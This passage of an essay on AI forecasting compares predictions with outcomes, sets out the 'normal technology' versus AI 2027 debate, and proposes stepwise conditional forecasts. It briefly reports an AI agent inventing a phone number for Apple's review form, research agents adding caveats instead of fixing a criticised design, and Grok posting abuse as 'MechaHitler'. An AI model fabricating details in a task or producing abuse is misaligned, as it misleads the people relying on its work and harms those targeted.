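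Later surveys provide stronger evidence that forecasters underestimated AI's abilities. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that AI would score 14% on hard programming problems in 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd reports that AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. In spring 2026, experts forecast METR's *time horizon*, the length of software task (in hours of skilled human work) that AI completes 80% of the time. Their median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, but METR measured 3.1 hours for one model before the survey closed.

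The evidence on effects, at least for sales and use, suggests the opposite of Patel's remark. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to earn at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. Most forecasters also expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. But revenue doesn't measure how much customers gain from AI.

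The idea that people expect effects too early comes mainly from individual predictions, such as those about radiologists and robotaxis. Todd found that company leaders were usually only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. The direction of error also changes over time. Simon and Newell expected milestones in chess and theorem proving decades too early.

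Recent surveys give moderate support to the first half of the claim and almost none to the second. They cover less than two years, and their results are not independent, since one better model can raise every score. The 421 forecasters came mostly from a newsletter's readers and followers, and half of them expected machines that could do every task by 2030. The measurements also come from few sources. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 71 quantitative results on AI progress, 52 of which came from METR's time-horizon project. Very few of the surveys' forecasts about medicines, jobs or growth, where the supposed bias matters most, have been resolved so far.

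Patel has since changed his own forecast. By November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

### Why famous cases are a biased sample

People remember bold predictions that failed, but the effects of a prediction that came true soon seem ordinary. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers what it calls the "loudest" predictions, and only one of the five it has settled came true. The annual State of AI Report, by contrast, grades every prediction it makes. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong, a success rate of 48%.

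The two lists contain different kinds of prediction, but selective memory alone could produce a gap this large. If half of all forecasts come true and people are four times as likely to remember a failure as a success, only 1 in 5 of the forecasts they remember will have come true.

Recent cases create another bias, because many of their consequences are not yet due. Suppose developers reached one milestone a year from 2017 to 2026, and each had its predicted effect six years later. At the end of 2026 an observer would see effects from only four of the ten, although all ten forecasts were correct. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial ends while most of the patients are still alive. They use statistical methods that account for how long they observed each patient, without assuming that the survivors will never die.

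Short deadlines make this worse, because the first forecasts to be settled come disproportionately from people who expected rapid change. The Ledger had settled five of its 11 predictions by September 2026, and the four that failed were all due by 2025 or earlier. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which reviews an essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, rated four of the eight main predictions as still open or too early to grade.

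Vaguely worded forecasts leave room for the grader's opinion. *AI 2027* predicted that coding agents would take instructions through messaging apps such as Slack or Teams and make substantial changes on their own. Agents did become more independent, but few people used them through those apps. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged the spirit of the prediction correct, but a strict grader could have marked it wrong. Similarly, the Ledger records Amodei's forecast about AI-written code as a failure, although it was roughly right for Anthropic if scripts and other throwaway code count.

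A grade of "partly right" can also obscure the difference between a milestone and its consequence. The State of AI Report predicted that opposition to data centres would become an American campaign issue and affect the 2026 election results. The opposition became an issue, but the prediction was graded only partly right because it also included an effect on the results. Readers who see only the total of 13 partly right predictions cannot tell how many got an event right but not its effect.

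### What an unbiased sample would look like

A fairer study would choose its sources, such as every issue of a forecasting journal over ten years, before looking at what happened. It would include every prediction that linked a milestone to a consequence, including forgotten ones. Graders who did not know the forecaster's name would judge the milestone and the consequence separately, and would not count an effect as missing before it was due.

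In a 2002 review, Richard Albright had a panel judge all 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in a 1967 book as very likely by 2000. The panel considered about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. A sample drawn mostly from computing would therefore have made Kahn and Wiener's record look much better than it was. The review mainly tested whether the innovations had arrived, not whether they had changed society as expected.

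The study would also have to be fairly large. Estimating how often a consequence follows its milestone, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, would require about 96 cases in which developers had reached the milestone and enough time had passed for the consequence to appear. The State of AI Report's entire list has 69 predictions, and many of them name no consequence.

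## Whether the pattern holds for more general AI

Many of the milestones came from systems with one narrow ability. Deep Blue couldn't design a better chess computer, and AlphaFold2 couldn't run the experiments that biologists needed next. A more general AI system might also work on the next step that limits progress, in which case the past record would be a poor guide to its effects.

Two groups have argued since April 2025 about whether more general AI will follow this pattern. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, expects AI to take over AI research first and to change almost everything else soon afterwards.

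### The case that effects will stay slow

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a technical advance to its effects into four stages. The examples below come from a talk by Narayanan published in *AI as Normal Technology*, which has the same title as the pair's original essay.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Limited computing power; researchers crowd around popular ideas |
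| Products | A code editor with built-in AI | Making a model reliable enough for real work |
| Early adoption | People who build simple apps with AI | Learning to use the product and changing habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | New laws, procedures and job structures, which many people have to agree on |

A high test score does little to speed up the second stage. Suppose two AI agents each complete 90% of tasks. One always succeeds at the same nine out of ten tasks, while the other has a one-in-ten chance of failing any task. A business could safely give the first agent those nine tasks, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work. For this reason, Kapoor, Narayanan and others have proposed measuring reliability separately from accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

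Developers also need lessons from the later stages to improve the earlier ones. AlphaZero mastered chess within hours because it could play against itself. *Lab vs. Life* points out that self-driving cars took about 20 years because companies had to learn from trials on real roads.

Many forecasters expect abrupt change once developers build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that no level of AI ability would have sudden effects. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a good milestone because the explosion was unmistakable and had immediate consequences.

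They think nobody will be able to tell when AGI has arrived. In 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. But whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on patients, so no laboratory test could show that a system meets this definition. Developers can easily check a definition based on test scores, but high scores don't show that a system is useful.

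Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish *capability*, the ability to solve a given task, from *power*, the ability to change the world. A system's power depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. They therefore expect society to keep control of very capable AI by limiting its power.

In September 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to correct some misreadings of their earlier essay. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving, so they don't count a disappointing model such as GPT-5 as support for their view, or a breakthrough as a refutation. They also expect large social effects, including ones nobody foresees. To show how hard these effects are to predict, they cite a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast the technology remarkably well but conceded to one of them that his predictions about its social effects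 had mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

### The case that general AI is different

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the *AI 2027* team, argues that generality removes many of the usual obstacles to adoption. To use an older AI tool for predicting sepsis, a hospital had to hold meetings, pay the developer, connect the tool to its computers and train its staff. A doctor who wants advice from a chatbot can open one and describe the patient. In the terms used for factory electrification, fewer complementary inputs are missing when a general system arrives.

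The project expects AI to improve AI research until it produces *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any person. Companies could then use it to tackle the remaining obstacles by designing robots, planning factories and persuading officials to cut red tape. The team agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that no single moment will divide the old world from the new, but it expects growth so steep that the absence of a sudden jump will make little practical difference.

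Amodei makes a more cautious case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to direct experiments as well as analyse them. But he lists things that intelligence can't easily overcome: experiments on living things take time, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, people and laws hinder progress, and nothing can break the laws of physics. He expects these limits to hold AI back at first, but he expects AI to find ways around many of them later. His forecast of a tenfold acceleration in biology already allows for them.

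*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025 by Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, sets out a position that Narayanan and Kapoor also signed. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a broadly normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. They disagree about whether a laboratory could build it that soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think its developers would first need long experience of using AI in the real world.

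### Which bottlenecks would better thinking remove?

Some slow steps consist mostly of thought, such as proving a theorem or choosing a molecule to make. Others take time no matter how much anyone knows, or exist because a law requires them. People disagree about whether greater intelligence could shorten the second kind too.

More general AI could speed up some clinical trials by designing more effective drugs. Amodei argues that trials are slow partly because most drugs work only slightly, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. The number they need is roughly proportional to 1/(size of effect)². A drug that worked twice as well would need about a quarter as many patients, or about 80 instead of the 320 in rentosertib's current trial. The company could finish recruiting much sooner, but it would still have to follow each patient for a year, and a small trial could miss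 rare side effects.

The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument about driving. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so AI may have needed decades only because it learns inefficiently from experience. This is a good reason not to treat 20 years as the minimum. But learning to drive was only part of the delay. Even a car that learned in an afternoon would have to drive an enormous distance to prove that it was safe, unless regulators accepted other proof.

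Legal and political obstacles are harder to assess. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. Better ideas would not help much there, because the difficulty is getting many organisations to act. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, complain that writers on AGI imagine it as an alkahest, the alchemists' universal solvent, which will dissolve human institutions and leave pure progress. The AI Futures Project's answer depends on an AI that doesn't exist yet. The persuasion experiments described earlier don't settle the question either, because they measured individuals' opinions and donations, not the decisions of institutions.

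Mathematics changed within months of AI's recent advances, while medicine has changed little. Both camps would expect this from today's AI, so it doesn't help us decide between them. A regulator accepting simulations instead of a large human trial would be better evidence for the AI Futures Project. If AI designed much better drugs and approval still took as long as before, that would favour Narayanan and Kapoor.

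### Can new firms bypass slow adopters?

The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. It cites studies in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. A doctor who once asked a chatbot about a drug interaction could count as a user in one study and not in the other, so the results depend heavily on what each survey asked.

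Time spent is a better measure than the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. It raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875%, which implies that each hour of use was worth about 15 minutes of extra work. Use has grown since then.

Slow adoption by existing firms might not matter if new ones replace them. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that nimble start-ups, or companies that ignore rules as Uber ignored taxi laws, could outcompete cautious rivals. How long this takes depends on how much faster the newcomers grow. If they start with 1% of a market and their sales grow by a factor of *g* each year relative to everyone else's, they reach half of it after

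ln 99 / ln g years

At g = 1.5, this takes about 11 years. At g = 3, it takes about four years, much less than the decades electricity took.

Waymo is probably the clearest real example of a company bypassing slow adopters. It launched its own ride service instead of waiting for taxi companies to adopt driverless cars, and its weekly rides grew eightfold between May 2024 and February 2026, a factor of about 3.3 a year. At that rate, it would match Uber's current volume of trips and deliveries in five to six years. But Waymo still had to map cities, win permits and buy cars, and it is unlikely to grow so fast for so long. Regulation also constrains Isomorphic Labs, which faces the same drug trials as its older competitors.

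The AI Futures Project's argument needs evidence that AI-based firms are rapidly taking market share in several ordinary industries. The Danish finding that small firms hired less after adopting AI doesn't settle this, because it doesn't show that those firms won customers from competitors. If AI-based firms stay small, or if older firms catch up by slowly reorganising, AI will spread much as earlier technologies did.

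### Do AI laboratories need the rest of the economy?

An AI company can use its own model without first persuading a hospital or retraining a factory's workers. The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much weaker when applied to AI companies, because they are lightly regulated and very good at using AI. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that automation will increase each leading lab's effective workforce from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

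Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better models would still have to go through the later stages before they changed the economy. They also doubt that AI research can accelerate without limit, since it needs computing power and data from the real world. They add that more papers may not help much, citing a study of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields with more papers.

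Evidence from the laboratories has moved towards the AI Futures Project's position. In their joint text, both camps expected AI research to accelerate "but not dramatically so" before strong AGI. A year later, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Under Anthropic's safety policy, a doubling is "dramatic" if AI is plausibly the cause, and the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, says she thinks it already has. METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

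What happens next depends on whether the acceleration causes further acceleration. The table compares three possibilities for a hypothetical laboratory that now makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in two.

| What it takes to double the pace again | Pace now | After 1 year | After 18 months | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two old-rate years of progress each time | 2 | 4 | 8 | No limit |
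| Two old-rate years at first, then twice as much each time | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Nothing achieves it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the first row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total time is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 years. In the second, friction makes each doubling harder, so every doubling takes a year. The two rows are identical for the first year, and current data cover roughly one doubling, so nobody can yet tell which row is closest to the truth. Cotra calculates that simple extrapolation with compounding leads to superintelligence within a year, while *Lossy self-improvement* emphasises the friction. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI research to become fully automated, a view he describes as reluctant. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* quotes his estimate of at least a 60% chance that this happens by the end of 2028.

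Even a large acceleration inside laboratories would not automatically spread beyond them. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that court cases, compliance rules and old computer systems would still slow the adoption of faster-improving models. But some effects, such as the recent rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, require very little adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor's chain is therefore a better guide to economic benefits than to harms that a few people can cause.

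### Does competition remove safeguards?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to keep slowing adoption where mistakes are costly. They examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Unreliable products lose customers and invite lawsuits, which gives companies reason to be careful, and regulators can give them more.

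The AI Futures Project says this describes the most conservative users. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released an update to its chatbot Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. xAI briefly took Grok offline, and millions of people kept using it. The project also expects governments to loosen safeguards to stay ahead of rivals. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people at AI companies talk about building superintelligence before China does and then beating China.

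Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a race would reward recklessness. They argue that knowledge of how to build AI spreads quickly between countries, so a lead of a few months matters much less than how well a country uses AI. But they leave military AI out of their analysis, and the AI Futures Project reasonably objects that no one can rule out an arms race without considering military uses.

Existing cases are mixed. Grok kept its users after a public failure, while Cruise lost its permit after one accident and later its funding. The difference may be that a chatbot's mistakes rarely injure anyone directly. OpenAI restricted its Astra model despite intense competition. Researchers could test whether competition weakens safeguards by checking whether companies shorten their safety tests when a rival releases a better model. Published test dates would partly show this, but outsiders can't see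 most of what happens before a release.

Both camps also treat the outcome as partly a choice. The *AI 2027* team has since written *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement and verify that neither is cheating. Rodriguez and Cox explain that in that scenario superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a decade of careful preparation.

### Could either side turn out to be wrong?

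Critics say that "normal technology" could describe almost any future. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* asks how "normal" can fit a world in which chief executives leave most of their big decisions to AI, a world Narayanan seems to consider possible. *AI is not normal technology* says that gradual effects do not imply that AI is normal. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological", and say they would have preferred the title "AI as Technology" if it had made their point clearly enough.

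They have nevertheless made claims that could be proved wrong. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They say their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if strong AGI is in use within a decade. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

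The donation experiment partly tested the persuasion claim, and AI did far better than professional canvassers. But giving away part of a small bonus is a very mild sacrifice, so the result is some evidence against the prediction but doesn't refute it.

Most of the other claims can't be tested for many years, but one commenter on the *misnomer* essay reports that Narayanan set a nearer test. He said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26. That period is almost over, but without a standard for "worked", people can still disagree about the result. The pair also describe their thesis as partly a recommendation, so if companies abandoned safeguards and AI spread very fast, the pair could blame society's choices rather than their own prediction.

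The opposing view has a similar weakness. Its supporters accept that AI will be fairly normal until strong AGI, so they can explain any disappointing effect before then by saying that the AI wasn't general enough. They also define strong AGI as a system that can do virtually every job better, faster and more cheaply, which comes close to assuming that it could transform the economy.

The team's earlier milestones have depended on judgement too. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how long a programming task AI would have to complete to replace a company's programmers, or whether any length would be enough. But at least one revision made the milestone easier to reach. In April, Kokotajlo had cut his own estimate of the required length from three years of human work to one, because a new model had impressed him.

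Their latest forecast is easier to prove wrong. If no superhuman AI researcher arrives by the end of 2027, and companies haven't deliberately slowed down, the team will have been wrong about what it considered likely. Its claim about consequences will take longer to test, since *AI 2027* predicted in April 2025 that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. If the AI researcher arrives on time but daily life and economic growth in 2035 are much the same as now, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about diffusion even for very general AI. If it doesn't arrive, slow economic change will be little evidence of what such a system would have done.

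## How to write forecasts that separate a milestone from its effects

Both camps in that debate could explain away a disappointing result, partly because forecasts about AI often combine an ability and its effects in a single prediction. A forecaster can prevent this by making separate predictions about the milestone, the consequence and the steps between them, each with a date and a test.

As an example, take the vague prediction "AI solves protein folding and transforms medicine". The cases so far suggest six steps for turning it into something that people can score:

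1. Name the consequence that matters, with a measure and a date. "Transforms medicine" could become "American regulators approve 75 new drugs a year instead of 50".
2. List the steps between the milestone and the consequence. Researchers have to learn what the newly modelled proteins do in disease, chemists have to find molecules that act on them, and those molecules have to work in patients.
3. Give each step a probability, assuming that the earlier steps have happened.
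4. Estimate the lag as a range of possible times, including the chance that the consequence never comes.
5. Choose an early indicator for each step, something that people can count years before the final result.
6. Decide in advance what result would show that the linking assumption was wrong.

Stating exactly what a forecast predicts would clear up some disputes. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between predicting that an ability will exist (often only inside the company that developed it), that it will be widely used, and that it will measurably change society. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

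### Combining the steps

Suppose the milestone has an 80% chance, and each of the three later steps has a 60% chance if the milestone is reached. If the three steps are independent of each other, the chance of the consequence is

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 17%

If they are fully correlated, so that either all three happen or none do, it is

0.8 × 0.6 = 48%

The truth is usually in between, because the steps share causes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a lack of structures was holding drug developers back. If it was, each later step has a 90% chance of happening. Otherwise, each has a 30% chance. The average for each step is still 60%, but the chance of all three is now (0.9³ + 0.3³)/2, or about 38%, and the chance of the consequence is 30%.

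| How the steps are related | First step | Second, if the first happens | Third, if both happen | Chance of the consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 60% | 60% | 17% |
| Partly correlated | 60% | 75% | 84% | 30% |
| Fully correlated | 60% | 100% | 100% | 48% |

The probabilities in the middle row rise because each success is evidence that structures were the obstacle. The answer can also fall below 17% if the steps compete for resources such as money or staff.

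### Adding the dates

A forecast with a deadline also has to allow for the lag. The chance that the consequence arrives by date T is

P(consequence by T) = Σ P(milestone at t) × P(lag ≤ T − t)

where the sum covers every possible milestone date *t* up to T. The table works this out for a deadline of 2035, using the partly correlated case. The forecaster thinks there is a 38% chance that the consequence will ever follow the milestone, but a smaller chance that it will do so within a few years.

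| Milestone date | Chance of that date | Years left until 2035 | Chance that the lag is short enough | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 7 | 30% | 9% |
| 2030 | 30% | 5 | 20% | 6% |
| 2032 | 20% | 3 | 5% | 1% |
| Total | 80% | | | 16% |

This forecaster can be 80% confident of the milestone and still give the consequence only a 16% chance by 2035. The forecaster gives the consequence a 30% chance of ever happening, and about half of that is for after 2035.

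The formula assumes that the lag doesn't depend on when the milestone comes. If people are already building the complementary inputs, a later milestone may have a shorter lag, and the forecaster should use a different estimate for each date. The formula also leaves out other routes to the consequence. For instance, manufacturing on a tiny scale arrived without any contribution from Feynman's motor.

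Similar past cases are the best guide to the lag between a milestone and its effects, but their lags vary widely. American factories took about 40 years to switch to electricity, new medicines usually take 10 to 15 years, and HAWK's designers withdrew it in a day. A forecaster should therefore choose cases that need similar complementary inputs, including those whose consequences haven't arrived yet.

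### The danger of long chains

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which implied an overall chance of at most 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's method then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%, according to *Multiple Stage Fallacy*.

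In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the main error was multiplying the wrong probabilities. The chance of passing the fifth stage should be estimated assuming Trump has already won the first four, which would make him a much stronger candidate than he seemed in 2015. People find it hard to revise their estimates enough when they only imagine such a success. They may also overlook ways to skip a stage, and they tend to choose middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding more stages.

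Small errors in the probability of each step compound. If each of eight steps has a 95% chance given that the earlier ones happened, the chance of all eight is 66%. A cautious forecaster who gives each step 85% will put the chance of all eight at 27%.

Yudkowsky goes too far in recommending that forecasters avoid breaking a forecast into steps and multiplying their probabilities. The multiplication is correct as long as each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. A forecaster who skips the steps may also miss an obstacle, as Hinton did when he assumed that hospitals would need few new radiologists once AI could read scans. An enthusiast can just as easily inflate a forecast by listing many routes to the same result. Five independent routes with a 20% chance each give a 67% chance that at least one works.

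Forecasters can protect themselves by using only three or four steps and considering whether each is necessary. They can also estimate the final probability directly before working through the steps, and look for the reason if the two estimates are far apart.

### Forecasts that assume a milestone

Several groups already ask for conditional forecasts. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked respondents to forecast economic growth and the labour force under three scenarios, ranging from slow to rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The researchers told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely it was adopted, and that an ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person.

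The Forecasting Research Institute's study summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that economists gave the rapid-progress scenario a 14% chance on average. Their median forecast for economic growth in 2050 was 3.5% a year under that scenario, compared with 2.5% without any assumption about AI. That extra percentage point would make the economy about 25% larger by 2050. But their 80% range for growth under rapid progress was wide, from 1% to 7%.

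Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected very capable AI to have different effects, not because they expected it to arrive at different times. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would therefore settle only a small part of the dispute, and better evidence about how those abilities would affect the economy would help more.

A conditional forecast doesn't by itself show that the milestone causes the effect. For example, heavy investment could produce both better AI and faster growth. It helps to ask for the probability of the consequence with and without the milestone, but even a large difference between them could have a common cause. The scenarios are also broad, covering everything from research to household robots, so judges may disagree in 2030 about which one came true.

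### Conditional trees

A forecaster also has to decide which early events are worth predicting. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way to find them. A conditional tree is a simple diagram that starts from a distant outcome and branches into earlier events that would make it more or less likely. The researchers chose the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and proceeded as follows:

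1. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking what plausible events would greatly change their estimate of the risk.
2. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions, checking for ways in which each could resolve wrongly.
3. They asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how their estimate of the risk would change if it did or didn't happen.
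4. They ranked the questions by *value of information*, which measures how much the answer should change a person's forecast on average.

A simple version of this measure shows why a dramatic event can make a poor question. Suppose a person puts the risk at 2%. An event with a 10% chance of happening would raise that estimate to 11% if it happened and lower it to 1% if it didn't. The average change is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 percentage points. An event that would raise the estimate to 50%, but has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, would change it by an average of about 0.1 points.

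Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. One of the five best, about revenue from deep learning (the technique behind modern AI), scored 1.68% of the maximum possible value, while Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test scored 0.27%. These forecasters evidently expected to learn more from a measure of AI's use than from a famous milestone.

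The comparison favoured the new questions somewhat, since the websites had not chosen theirs to predict extinction. Only eight superforecasters took part, and they spent no more than a minute on each question. The scores measure how much they *expected* to change their minds, and researchers can't check whether they do until the answers start to come in. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the questions to the public, which may provide a larger sample.

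The method also takes a lot of work, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview and perhaps using AI to help. They have not yet shown that it works as well outside AI risk, but nothing in it is specific to extinction. A forecaster could start with drug approvals and ask biologists which results over the next five years would most change their estimate.

### Testing whole tasks and counting use

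Benchmarks usually provide the first evidence that developers have reached a milestone, but there is a large gap between a benchmark result and any effect on the world. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes tests that cover part of this gap. In an open-world evaluation, an AI agent attempts one long, realistic task, often with real websites or customers. People may help the agent with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and experts study the record of what it did instead of relying on a single score.

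In the first test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some login details. It also invented a phone number for Apple's review form. The test cost about $1,000. Developing the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it. A coding benchmark would not have revealed the invented phone number or the cost of waiting for approval.

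A harder version tests whether AI can do research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original researchers graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, and when an AI reviewer criticised the design, they added caveats instead of changing it. The agents also spent less than half of their budget.

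A forecast that used engineering ability as a proxy for research ability would have gone wrong at this step. But the evidence is limited, because the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, two papers are a very small sample, and developers have released stronger models since the July publication. Narayanan and Kapoor, who worked on both projects, also expect AI's effects to be slow, which could have biased the work. They helped to address that concern by releasing the reviews and some of the agents' records.

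The question "Will a conference accept a paper written by AI?" would be better if it specified how many papers a company may submit and required the company to report them all. Otherwise, a company can submit many papers and announce only the successes. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

Open-world evaluations show what AI can do at its best, not how often it succeeds or whether anyone will use it. To measure those, forecasters need field trials and counts of use and output. In software, they could measure the share of merged code that AI writes, the number of finished programs and how many people use them. Costa likewise recommends combining several kinds of measurement, because no single score can replace the rest.

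A forecast that relies on a test score also has to specify the version of the test. Among the seven models Costa compared, a twofold difference on the old version of METR's time-horizon test corresponded to a difference of about 2.3 times on the new one. At that rate, an eightfold rise on the old version would be about a twelvefold rise on the new one, so the revision alone could determine whether a forecast came true.

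*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single scale to avoid relying on any one test. Extending the trend, it projects that by October 2028 AI could complete software tasks that take a person about 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. This forecast of the milestone is useful, but a company would need further assumptions to predict how much more software it could sell.

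### The protein forecast rewritten

In January 2020, before AlphaFold2's success, a forecaster could have split the vague prediction into the questions below. The deadlines run from the date the milestone is reached, and the forecaster would cancel the later questions if nobody reached it by the end of 2024.

| Step | Question | Deadline | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Has a program reached a median GDT-TS of 90 at CASP? | End of 2024 | Yes, in November 2020 |
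| Access | Can anyone download predictions for most catalogued proteins for free? | 2 years after the milestone | Yes, since July 2022 |
| Biology | Have papers on proteins without an experimental structure risen by 20%, relative to proteins with one? | 4 years | Yes, by 35 to 40% |
| Early drug work | Have tests of small molecules on those proteins risen by 20%, on the same comparison? | 4 years | Probably not, but the estimate is imprecise |
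| Trials | Do 300 drugs a year enter human trials against proteins whose shape researchers knew only from a prediction when they began? | 10 years | Not due |
| Success in patients | Have at least 29% of the first 200 such drugs to finish Phase II passed, as drugs usually do? | 17 years | Not due |
| Consequence | Do American regulators approve an average of 75 new drugs a year? | Years 21 to 25 | Not due |

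Working backwards from the consequence keeps the thresholds consistent. Regulators now approve about 50 drugs a year, and the forecast requires 25 more. About 8% of drugs that enter trials reach the market, so a little over 300 more would have to enter trials each year (25 ÷ 0.08). Twenty or thirty more would be good news for patients, but too few to produce the 25 extra approvals.

The question about early drug work shows that even a precise threshold can fail. Hill and Stein's estimate was close to zero, but its margin of error included rises of well over 20%. The forecaster should have specified whether to use the central estimate or to wait for better data.

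This question is also the best early test of the linking assumption. Suppose the forecaster initially gives a 60% chance that a lack of structures was holding drug developers back. If it was, there is an 80% chance that tests will have risen by 20% by the four-year deadline, and if it wasn't, there is only a 20% chance. If a precise study then finds no such rise, the probability that structures were the obstacle falls to

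(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 27%

Writing these numbers down in advance makes disappointing results harder to dismiss later. The forecaster could still believe that AI will transform medicine, but would need a different reason.

Asking about the milestone and its consequence separately also makes it possible to grade each forecast separately. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If two people both give the milestone 80%, but one gives the consequence 48% and the other 17%, and the milestone is reached without the consequence, both score 0.04 on the milestone. On the consequence, the first scores 0.23 and the second 0.03. One case isn't enough to tell who is the better forecaster, but scores over many cases would show whether a person's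 errors are in forecasting the technology or its effects.

### Slow results and uncertain causes

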